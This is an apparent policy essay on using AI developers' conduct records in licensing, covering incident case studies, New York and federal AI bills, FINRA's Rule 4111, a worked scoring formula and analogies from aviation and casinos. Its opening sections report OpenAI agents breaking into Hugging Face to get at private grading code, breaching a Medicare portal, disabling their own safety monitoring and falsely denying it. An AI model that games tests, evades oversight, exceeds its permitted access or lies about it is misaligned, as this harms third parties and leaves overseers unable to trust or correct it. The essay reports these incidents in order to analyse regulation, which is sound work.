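OpenAI's incidents are the most directly relevant to frontier AI, because they show a developer failing to contain its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI reported that, on July 19, five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

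OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called it a clear violation of federal law. That is less certain than he suggested, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack anyone. California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing instead that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

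Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends on what it knew beforehand. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), and most dated from May or June. OpenAI had plenty of warning if it knew about those cases in July, but less if it found them only when it searched its records after the attack. In that case, a regulator might ask why its monitoring had missed them.

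In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". For a record test, the delay could matter more than the breach. It would be a serious failure of candour if OpenAI knew of the breach in June, but evidence of poor monitoring if OpenAI discovered it in September and reported it promptly.

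On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. That admission was candid, but the cases suggest that OpenAI still hadn't fixed the underlying problem three months after its warning shot. OpenAI published many of these incidents itself, so a regulator that simply counted them would be penalizing it for disclosure.

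The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, which allege that the companies' chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide. In the best-known case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. The company has since added parental controls.

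### Anthropic

In Anthropic's biggest legal case, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the company could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library out of pirated ones. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies, and Alsup wrote that one of its founders knew one of the collections was unauthorized. The company settled in September 2025, before a trial to decide the damages and whether the infringement was wilful. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. It admitted no liability and stressed that the court had ruled in its favor on training.

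What the judge wrote about the founder makes this case more relevant to a record test than most copyright disputes.

A November 2026 finding about Anthropic's safety reporting is more relevant. METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was speeding up. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research.

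Anthropic's understatement may have been honest, since the acceleration is hard to measure and the company had given METR the internal data behind its estimate. In October it had also given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and it had no right to veto their reports. But it then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help others accelerate too. A regulator that could see the redacted evidence could check that explanation. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, saying it had based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

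The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticized Anthropic's military work, and mentioned a reported link between its models and an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't break the company's rules, because a human had made the final decision. Nobody has established what part, if any, Anthropic's model played, so a regulator shouldn't count the deaths against the company. The regulator could reasonably ask why Anthropic knew so little about how a customer was using its model.

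In a statement published on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also criticized the company for dropping its commitment to pause. By November 24, they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

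The statement should count for very little under a record test, however many people signed it, because it is a judgment about the company, and a regulator that relied on it would be considering reputation instead of conduct. But the signatories' two complaints are about conduct that a regulator could investigate.

### Promises that weren't law

In 2023, Anthropic voluntarily promised to stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In his letter, Sanders cited this promise alongside two from 2025. Meta had said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk if it couldn't reduce that risk, and OpenAI had said it would halt development at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

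Sanders argued that AI had reached that point and that the companies had betrayed their promises by continuing. As evidence, he cited the loss of control over AI models, the use of AI to create new viruses and the CIA director's comparison of AI models to nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't establish that any of the three promises was broken. Each promise had its own condition, and the company that made it kept the right to decide when the condition was met. To judge whether a company broke its promise, an outsider would have to know what its tests found and which safeguards were in place.

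The letter also leaves out the clearest change, which came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone while competitors continued would help nobody. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

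Anthropic dropped the promise openly. If it had kept the promise in print and secretly ignored it, regulators would have reason to doubt its other statements. Instead, they have learned that the company will give up a voluntary safeguard when it thinks the safeguard would put it at too great a disadvantage against competitors. A sensible response would be to write the important safeguards into the terms of a licence, which the developer couldn't change alone.

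Some promises are more ambiguous. In 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. xAI's case is much simpler because its promise had a date that anyone can check. The company missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August.

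California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some promises legally binding by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may change the framework, but they have to publish the change and their reasons. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI said that the safeguards weren't required for that model, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it was confident it had complied. Neither a court nor the state has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

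ARI accuses all three leading developers of weakening their safety commitments or finding ways around them in the last two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. Even if that is entirely right, it does little to help a regulator choose between the three. The regulator would have to ask how each developer did this, including whether it announced the change beforehand and whether it needed the change to release a particular model.

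Broken promises should therefore usually count for less than broken laws. Treating them the same would also give developers a reason to promise nothing. The exception is a promise a company made to win something, such as a government contract or lighter regulation, while already planning to break it, because that is deception.

### What the AI Safety Index can add

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

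The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The institute gave them absolute standards for each grade but let each expert decide how to weight the indicators. It averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, Meta with a D+ and xAI with an F. Microsoft wasn't included.

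Past conduct plays only a small part in these grades. One new indicator covers serious safety incidents and how the company responded, but it is one of nine indicators of current harm. If the experts weighted them equally, it would make up 1/54 of the overall grade. Improving from an F to an A on it would then raise a company's score by about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, less than a fifth of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the other indicators of current harm are benchmark tests of models and technical safeguards, and the institute concedes that they probably understate the real harm.

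The index, published in July, also omits the break-in at Hugging Face, Meta's settlement with the states and METR's finding about Anthropic's risk report, because these came after it stopped collecting evidence. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't judge how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The truthfulness of the reports and the security of the weights would be among a licensing regulator's main concerns.

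Two indicators would be hard to defend in a licensing decision. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. A campaign group is entitled to grade companies on such things, but a government that refused permission partly because a developer hadn't signed the statement would be punishing it for its opinions. The experts' individual grades are also confidential, so a company that lost a licence over its score couldn't find out who had marked it down or question them.

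The index is much more useful as a guide to the evidence. For example, its reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but objected that the company had enforced an agreement barring a former employee from criticizing it. They also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers, and they couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. A regulator could follow up each point with its own questions and document requests.

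### Comparing the records

The table shows how the main cases differ. "Outside review" means that someone independent examined the evidence without a trial.

| Case | Status | What the company knew | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: privacy order of 2012 | Settled without admission | The order had told it what not to do | New board committee and personal certificates; the FTC later alleged further breaches |
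| Meta: young users in New Mexico | Adjudicated; Meta planned to appeal | The jury found that it knew of harm and concealed what it knew about exploitation | Court-ordered payments |
| Meta: young users in 47 states | Settled without admission | A former director testified that internal studies showed more harm than it disclosed | Time limits and an independent auditor |
| Meta: chatbot rules for minors | Document confirmed by Meta; Zuckerberg's role alleged | Safety staff had allegedly warned him | Removed the passages; suspended teenagers' access to AI characters |
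| Google: children's data on YouTube | Settled without admission | It had allegedly advertised its young audience to toymakers | Changed how it treats data from children's videos |
| Google: tracking in apps | Adjudicated; Google planned to appeal | The jury did not find malice | Google disputed the verdict |
| Microsoft: 2023 email breach | Outside review | It knew for months that its public explanation was wrong | Accepted responsibility; tied executives' pay to security |
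| xAI: sexualized images | Illegality alleged | Outside groups had warned it | Restricted image editing |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | Outside review; legal liability alleged | Depends on when it learned of earlier incidents | More failures disclosed in October |
| OpenAI: agents that weakened monitoring | Self-reported | It said it had no satisfying explanation | Cause still unexplained in October |
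| Anthropic: pirated books | Settled without admission, after a ruling partly against it | The judge wrote that a founder knew one collection was unauthorized | Agreed to destroy the files |
| Anthropic: understated acceleration | Outside review | It had the internal data that METR later used | Later announced that it had crossed its threshold |

Every company in the table has a past violation or serious incident, so a rule that excluded developers for either would leave nobody to build frontier AI. Comparing the number of cases would also be misleading, because Meta and Google have had billions of users for many years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have sold products to the public for only a few. The table lists a verdict that Meta concealed a harm, and no comparable verdict against the other five companies. But that verdict concerned social media, whereas the attack by OpenAI's agents on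 another company is much closer to the kind of catastrophe that a frontier AI law would try to prevent.

The companies rank differently again if a regulator considers what they knew and how honest they were about it. Meta looks worst on knowledge because its own staff and studies had allegedly identified the problems. Hackers working for a foreign government breached Microsoft, but Microsoft chose to leave a false explanation online for months. OpenAI and Anthropic have been more open in some respects. OpenAI published its agents' failures and Anthropic gave METR access, but the Medicare delay and the redactions still need explaining.

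Repair is the hardest part of these records to compare, because most repairs are recent and the companies describe them in their own words. Microsoft's acceptance of responsibility is encouraging, but a regulator would want to know whether its security staff now catch intrusions before its customers do. Meta's auditor will eventually provide similar evidence about its protections for teenagers. The best test for OpenAI would be to have outsiders repeat the July evaluation and see whether its agents still escape.

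## Turning a record into a decision

A regulator with complete records for all six companies would still have to decide how to act on them. It could leave the decision to an official's judgment or publish a formula. Either way, it would need responses milder than refusing permission. The few AI bills with a record test mostly rely on judgment.

### Record clauses in AI bills

The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (A. 3356), a New York bill, is the clearest example. It would require a licence from New York's secretary of state to operate any "high-risk" AI system in the state. That category is much wider than frontier AI and includes software that steers cars or scores people's credit.

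The secretary could refuse a licence over the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant or anyone associated with it. These qualities would have to "command the confidence of the community" and justify a belief that the applicant would run the business honestly, fairly and efficiently. The wording closely follows New York's law on licensed lenders. Community confidence is close to reputation risk, which American bank supervisors abandoned as too subjective. An applicant would have to pass both parts of the test, so an honest but unpopular developer could fail. The clause doesn't specify which conduct counts, or for how many years.

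The developer's record would still matter after it got the licence. The secretary could revoke the licence after learning of any fact that would clearly have justified refusing it at the start. A company would need a supplemental licence for each new system, on the same terms. Officials would consider earlier violations when deciding how often to review a system. If a developer knew that its system probably needed a licence and deliberately failed to register it, the secretary could bar the people involved from getting future licences, and the bill sets no maximum term for the ban. The state would also send its final findings to any other state agency that licenses the same business.

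At a hearing under the bill, a developer could bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, and the state would have to decide on the preponderance of the evidence. The developer's first appeal would go to the department that had ruled against it. The bill requires the secretary to give written reasons and advice on how to get approval when rejecting a change to a system's source code, but the clause on licence refusals requires only a notice of the denial. A developer refused a licence because of its character might therefore be told less about the decision than one whose code change was rejected.

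In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill for Congress, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). Developers of the riskiest systems would have needed separate permits for their hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights and for release. A new agency would have scored each application, partly on the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans and partly on its demonstrated ability to forecast what its models could do. The bill left most of the criteria to the agency.

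The group's 2025 version, the Responsible AI Act, relies much more on outside audits. According to the Center for AI Policy's announcement (2025), independent auditors would have to certify a developer's safeguards against catastrophe. A federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit for release. Neither the announcement nor the Center's *Model Legislation* (2025), a page introducing the bill, mentions reputation. This suggests that reputation is no longer prominent in the bill, although a short summary could easily leave out one scoring factor.

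### Mowshowitz's dilemma

Mowshowitz took the reputation factor to mean that officials could refuse a permit to a developer that followed the rules, either because they felt uneasy about the company or because it had annoyed them. He thought the clause might be used to deny Elon Musk a permit or to keep out newcomers.

But he also saw a serious problem with ignoring trustworthiness. If every developer that meets the technical requirements gets a permit, the rules have to ensure safety even when a developer looks for loopholes and behaves well only where it can be caught. Such rules would have to be much stricter, and careful developers would have to follow them too. Even then, he thought, written rules could not cover some of the risks.

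The earlier example of 100 developers, 10 of them careless, shows roughly how much a record test could help. Imposing strict measures on everyone would burden 90 careful developers. Limiting the measures to developers that have ignored a warning would reduce that number to fewer than 4, but the measures would then not apply to 6 of the 10 careless developers.

A regulator that misses six out of ten careless developers misses far too many when the danger is a catastrophe. It should therefore set minimum requirements for every developer, add more for those with a record of harm, and exempt no one for having a clean record. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because the minimum still has to protect against careless developers whom nobody has identified.

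Favouritism is a danger even without a record test. In August 2026, ARI complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasted an "informal, ad hoc evaluation process" with rules that companies can read in advance. A published record test would at least give a developer grounds to object if officials treated a rival with a similar history more leniently.

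Mowshowitz disliked the idea of scoring applications because a developer would gather expensive resources, try to score as highly as it could and then hope for permission, without knowing what would be enough. He wanted clear safety and security requirements instead. This objection is strongest for a decision about release, when the developer has already paid for training. A regulator can examine a developer's record earlier, so it could tell the developer where it stood before training started.

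### Penalties that rise for repeat violations

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses a developer's record without requiring anyone to judge the developer's character. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that fail to publish a required document or report an incident, make a false statement about catastrophic risk, or break their own safety framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

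The Act originally set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum for a repeat violation is still three times that for a first, but it is now $3 million, only 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue of the smallest company covered. The Act doesn't specify how long a first violation counts, or whether two violations in the same lawsuit count as a first and a second.

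Under the federal FRONTIER Act, most penalties would instead grow with each day a violation lasts. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million per violation per day and mentions no increase for repeat offenders. A developer that broke a reporting rule for a single day in each of three years would face at most $7 million in New York and $3 million under the federal bill. A developer that broke the rule once, but for 30 days, would face at most $1 million in New York, if the courts treated that as one violation, and $30 million under the federal bill. The federal bill would therefore give a developer a stronger reason to end a violation, while New York's law gives it a stronger reason not to commit another. Because the federal bill aims to displace New York's RAISE Act, Congress would have to choose between the two approaches or combine them.

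RAISE also requires disclosures that a record test would need. A large developer must file a statement of who owns it and renew it at least every two years. A private company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50%, so many public companies will have no owners to list.

### A formula with people behind it

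American stockbroking has a more developed way of acting on firms' records. Its self-regulator, FINRA, has used Rule 4111 since 2022 to identify firms with far more misconduct than others of their size. Once a year it calculates six measures for each firm. They cover:

- final cases against the firm's brokers;
- pending cases against them;
- brokers the firm dismissed or investigated over alleged misconduct;
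- final cases against the firm itself;
- pending cases against the firm;
- brokers who came from firms that regulators had expelled.

Final cases count for five years. FINRA adjusts the figures for the number of brokers and sets different thresholds for firms of different sizes, which corrects for some of the exposure problem. A firm must reach the threshold on at least two measures, one of which must concern final cases or expelled firms. Pending accusations can therefore count against a firm but cannot put it on the list by themselves.

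FINRA's staff then check the result, removing events that the calculation counted twice and considering whether the firm has already dealt with the problem. A firm that reaches the thresholds for the first time gets one chance to bring its figures back below them by cutting staff. It has 30 business days to do this, and it can't rehire the people it dismisses for a year.

If the firm doesn't do so, FINRA can require it to put money or securities into a separate account and bar it from withdrawing them without permission. FINRA sets the deposit high enough to change the firm's behaviour but tries not to put it out of business. FINRA can also impose other conditions on the firm's business. The firm can argue that the label is wrong or the deposit too large, and ask for an expedited hearing.

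The formula only determines which firms FINRA must examine, and people decide what happens to those firms. This is a good compromise for AI as well. Officials would have to explain why they skipped an examination that a company's score required, if they wanted to favour it, or why they scrutinised a company with a low score, if they wanted to punish it. Staff could still correct the formula when it produced an absurd result.

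The chance to cure would need to change, though. A brokerage can improve its figures by cutting staff, because many of the events are recorded against individual brokers, but those brokers may find work at a competitor, as many of the financial advisers in the earlier study did. An AI developer that dismissed an engineer for turning off a safeguard might still have the procedures that allowed the engineer to do so. A better cure would be to fix the fault and have outsiders test the repair.

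An AI regulator would also lack the data to set such thresholds well. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can see what an unusual record looks like and check whether firms above a threshold go on to have more trouble. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an AI regulator would have to choose its thresholds largely by judgment.

### A worked score

Suppose an AI regulator gave each item on a developer's record points according to this invented formula:

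points = severity × relevance × proof × 0.5^(age/5) × share unrepaired

Severity runs from 1 to 5, while relevance, proof and the share of harm left unrepaired each run from 0 to 1. The age term halves an item's weight every five years, so conduct from ten years ago has a quarter of its original weight. A developer with at least 2 points gets conditions on its permission, and one with at least 5 gets a hearing on whether to refuse permission.

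The developer in this example has three items on its record. A court ruled against it in a privacy case seven years ago, and it has repaired about half of the problem. Six months ago it admitted a serious incident with one of its AI models, and it has repaired a quarter of that problem. It also faces a claim, filed a year ago, that no court has decided.

| Item | Severity | Relevance | Proof | Age in years | Share unrepaired | Points |
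|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy ruling | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Admitted AI incident | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.80 |
| Pending claim | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |

The total is 3.52, so the developer gets conditions. It would get them even if the regulator dropped the privacy ruling and the pending claim, because the AI incident alone is worth 2.80. All the difficult arguments about whether social media and untested accusations should count make no difference to this decision. Other choices make much more:

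| Change | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight halves every two years instead of five | 2.94 | Conditions |
| A court upholds the pending claim | 4.82 | Conditions |
| The developer repairs the AI incident completely | 0.72 | No conditions |
| The developer denies the AI incident, so proof falls to 0.25 | 1.42 | No conditions |
| A lenient official rates the AI incident 3 for severity and half repaired | 2.12 | Conditions |
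| A strict official rates it 5 for severity and not repaired at all | 5.38 | Refusal hearing |

The last two rows are the most troubling. Each official stays within one point of the original severity rating and a quarter of the original estimate of repair, yet the lenient one barely imposes conditions and the strict one calls a refusal hearing. Decimal places make the score look more exact than the judgments behind it. A regulator could reduce the differences between officials by publishing examples of each severity level and having two people score every item separately.

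The thresholds are just as arbitrary. If conditions began at 4 points instead of 2, this developer would face none. If a court upheld the pending claim, the developer's total would be just short of triggering a refusal hearing. If the regulator also raised that claim's relevance from 0.5 to 0.6, the total would reach 5.17 and trigger one. Nobody can measure relevance that precisely. When a total is close to a threshold, the regulator should therefore examine the case more closely instead of letting the total decide it.

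How quickly old conduct fades barely affects today's total, but it greatly affects how long the conditions last. If the developer did nothing more and had no new incidents, its score would take about four years to fall below 2, which is a long time in AI. If the weight halved every two years, that would take about 13 months. The study of financial advisers also supports the faster rate, because the extra risk after a case of misconduct halved about every 2.3 years.

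Even 13 months is a long time for conditions to continue after a developer has solved the problem, but the developer can end them sooner. Its score falls below 2 once it has repaired about two-thirds of the AI incident, which gives it a strong reason to make the repairs.

Rewarding denial is a serious flaw. The developer faces conditions because it admitted the incident. If it had disputed the incident, it would have avoided them until somebody proved what happened. If the regulator could make its own findings, as the FDA can, a denial would delay the conditions only a little.

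The formula can also give too much credit for repair. Because it multiplies its factors, a fully repaired item scores zero, even if it was a deliberate lie to the regulator. The board in the South Texas nuclear case thought that an intentional lack of candour might justify refusal whatever the company had done since. An AI regulator could follow the board by sending any proven deception about safety straight to a hearing instead of scoring it.

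Adding up the points can also penalize companies for being large. Eight old privacy rulings like the one in the example would total 2.27, enough to trigger conditions even if the company had no AI incidents. A company with billions of users might collect eight such rulings while being more careful than its competitors, because the formula doesn't correct for exposure or give credit for good conduct.

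A regulator could fix both faults by setting the points for each item equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, described earlier. Adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the ratios in Bayes' rule. With logarithms to base 2, each point doubles the odds that the developer is careless. In the earlier example, a serious harm would be worth 1.6 points and an ignored warning 3.3. A developer with starting odds of 1 to 9 would begin at −3.2 points and reach 1.7 with both items on its record. That score corresponds to a 77% probability of carelessness, the same as before.

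On this scale, the company with 3 billion users and only three incidents would get about −4 points, because its record is evidence that it is careful. Unlike the points in the simpler formula, these points measure the strength of the evidence. But the regulator would need likelihood ratios that nobody has measured for AI, and it would still double count items with the same cause. For now, I would use the simple score to decide which companies to examine and try to collect the data for a better one.

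### From extra inspection to refusal

A regulator's mildest response to a bad record is to scrutinize the developer more closely, for example by inspecting it more often or requiring outsiders to repeat its tests. Weak evidence is enough to justify these measures because they do little harm if the developer turns out to be careful. The developer loses some time, and the regulator gains useful evidence about it.

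The next step is to attach conditions to the permission. A regulator could require a developer to keep certain logs, give its security staff the power to stop a release, or make a deposit as under Rule 4111. A deposit would have to be very large to influence a company that spends billions on computing. The deposit might work better if the developer got the money back as soon as an outside evaluator confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

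Limits on growth are more serious. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded similar planes. On January 24 it let them return to service after inspection but refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production above 38 planes a month.

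Boeing already had a bad record when the panel blew out. Two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 had killed 346 people, and in 2021 the company had admitted that two of its employees deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. After the blowout, the FAA also sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and required a plan to fix the company's quality problems. In October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 planes a month.

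It's hard to tell how much the cap contributed to any improvement. Boeing built far fewer than 38 planes a month for much of 2024, partly because of its own quality problems and a strike, so for a long time the cap restricted its plans more than its output. But the cap suited the danger well. Boeing could keep building planes at a pace it could manage, but had to show that its factories worked properly before speeding up. The FAA could also relax the limit gradually, whereas the Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap all at once.

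An AI regulator could similarly limit how many agents a developer runs at once inside the company, or how much computing power it uses to train its next model. If the developer's monitoring had failed with 1,000 agents, the regulator might allow only 100 until an outsider had tested the new monitoring, then allow 300 and have it tested again. This would slow the developer less than a ban would, and each step would produce evidence for deciding the next.

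### Crown: unsuitable but open

A regulator sometimes concludes that a company is unfit to hold a licence but can't close it without hurting many other people. Australian regulators faced this problem with the casino company Crown Resorts. In February 2021 an inquiry in New South Wales found Crown unsuitable to run its new casino in Sydney, largely because its accounts had been used to launder money and it had dealt with gambling promoters linked to organized crime. That October, a royal commission in Victoria found Crown unsuitable to run its much larger casino in Melbourne. Among other things, Crown had failed to protect problem gamblers, underpaid casino tax and misled the regulator.

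The commissioner, Ray Finkelstein, advised against cancelling the Melbourne licence immediately, because that would harm employees, suppliers and others who had done nothing wrong. Victoria instead appointed a special manager to oversee the casino for two years, with access to its records and the power to give its directors binding instructions. After the two years, Crown would automatically lose the licence unless the regulator was satisfied that the company had become suitable to hold it.

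Regulators usually have to take a difficult step to close a company, but in Victoria, Crown's Melbourne casino would have closed unless the regulator acted to keep it open. This made the threat of closure more believable than an ordinary warning to a firm too important to exclude, and Crown had to prove that it had changed. The investment firm Blackstone bought Crown in 2022, and the company's management and controls changed extensively. In March 2024 the regulator decided that Crown could keep its licence.

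Crown recovered before anyone had to carry out the threat, so we can't know whether Victoria would have let thousands of people lose their jobs. An AI regulator could still use the same arrangement for a developer that had lied about its tests. The developer could keep running its existing models under an outside manager with a veto over new ones, and its permission to train would expire on a fixed date unless it had proved that its reports were reliable.

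The manager would be hard to find. A former regulator can learn how a casino works, but few people understand frontier AI well enough to overrule a laboratory, and many who do have worked for a competitor or own shares in one. Two years would also be too long. Six months might be enough if the developer had to fix one reporting system, though probably not if it had to replace most of its managers.

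### The proposed pause on Meta's new products

The FTC's May 2023 proposal would have stopped Meta from launching new or modified products until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme fully complied with the FTC's existing order. The assessor had already found gaps in the programme. The FTC also proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data about users under 18.

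The pause appears never to have taken effect. Meta challenged the proceeding in court, arguing among other things that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional. Judges declined to stop the case, but two years after the proposal the FTC still hadn't made a final decision. Meanwhile, Meta kept launching products, including AI ones.

The FTC was trying to add the pause to an order it had negotiated years earlier, so it had to justify the change while Meta carried on as before. An AI regulator would have a stronger position if it specified in the original permission what would trigger a pause, who could lift it and how soon the developer would get a hearing.

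A pause also has to fit the misconduct. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya supported starting the case but doubted that the proposed limits on young users' data were closely enough connected to the violations. A pause on every product has a similar weakness. If a developer's agents have escaped from a test environment, the regulator has good reason to delay a more capable agent but little reason to delay a new photo filter.

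The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have some of these features. According to the summary, each order would have to state why the Commerce Department had restricted a model and what conditions would end the restriction, and the department would have to lift it once the developer met them. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. But the department could issue an order only if a particular model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer's bad record wouldn't be enough on its own.

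### Choosing a response

A regulator should refuse permission only as a last resort, mainly when it can't believe a developer and can't check what the developer is doing. Most milder responses depend partly on what the developer reports, so they fail if the developer hides incidents or gives testers the wrong version of a model.

The developer with 3.52 points is far from refusal. The incident it admitted accounts for most of its score, so its conditions should address that incident. Suppose its agents escaped from 12 of 100 test runs when the problem first appeared and from 9 after the first repairs, which would give the unrepaired share of 0.75. The regulator could let the developer keep selling its current models, hold back larger ones and have outsiders repeat the test every month. If the agents later escaped from only 4 runs, the unrepaired share would be a third and the total would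 fall to 1.96, just low enough to end the conditions under the formula. I would keep them in place anyway, because four escapes in 100 runs is still dangerous, whatever the developer's record.

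## Preventing concealment and political misuse

The developer in the scoring example faced conditions mainly because it had admitted an incident. If it had kept the incident secret, it would have faced none. A record test therefore gives developers a reason to hide what goes wrong. It also gives officials a new way to hurt a company they dislike, because they can present a political grudge as a concern about character.

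### When concealment pays

A developer that reports an incident is certain to bear the cost of reporting it. A developer that hides one pays only if somebody finds out. Honesty is the cheaper choice when:

chance of discovery × total cost of getting caught > cost of reporting

If a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, getting caught must cost the developer more than five times as much as reporting for concealment to be more expensive on average. For example, if reporting an incident would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million, getting caught would have to cost more than $250 million, including the cost of the delay it was trying to avoid.

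New York's RAISE Act falls far short of this. Its maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so at a 20% chance of discovery the expected penalty is at most $200,000. The federal FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $1 million a day would work better. If every day of silence counted toward the penalty, the maximum would reach $250 million after 250 days.

A government can also make discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery is 50%, getting caught has to cost only twice as much as reporting. Large rewards for whistleblowers, like the one in the Ranbaxy case, would make it riskier for an AI company's managers to keep a secret that dozens of staff know. Or the government can make reporting cheaper. If reporting cost the developer $10 million instead of $50 million, a total cost of just over $50 million for getting caught would be enough even with a 20% chance of discovery.

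### Aviation's protected reports

American aviation has encouraged reporting for 50 years by reducing the penalties for those who report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

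The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and had NASA take it over the following year, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record it, but it generally waives the penalty for anyone who filed within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other in the previous five years.

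Because reporting to the system is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens. The system also protects individuals rather than airlines. Under a separate programme for companies, the FAA forgoes a fine if the company discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency discovers it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause.

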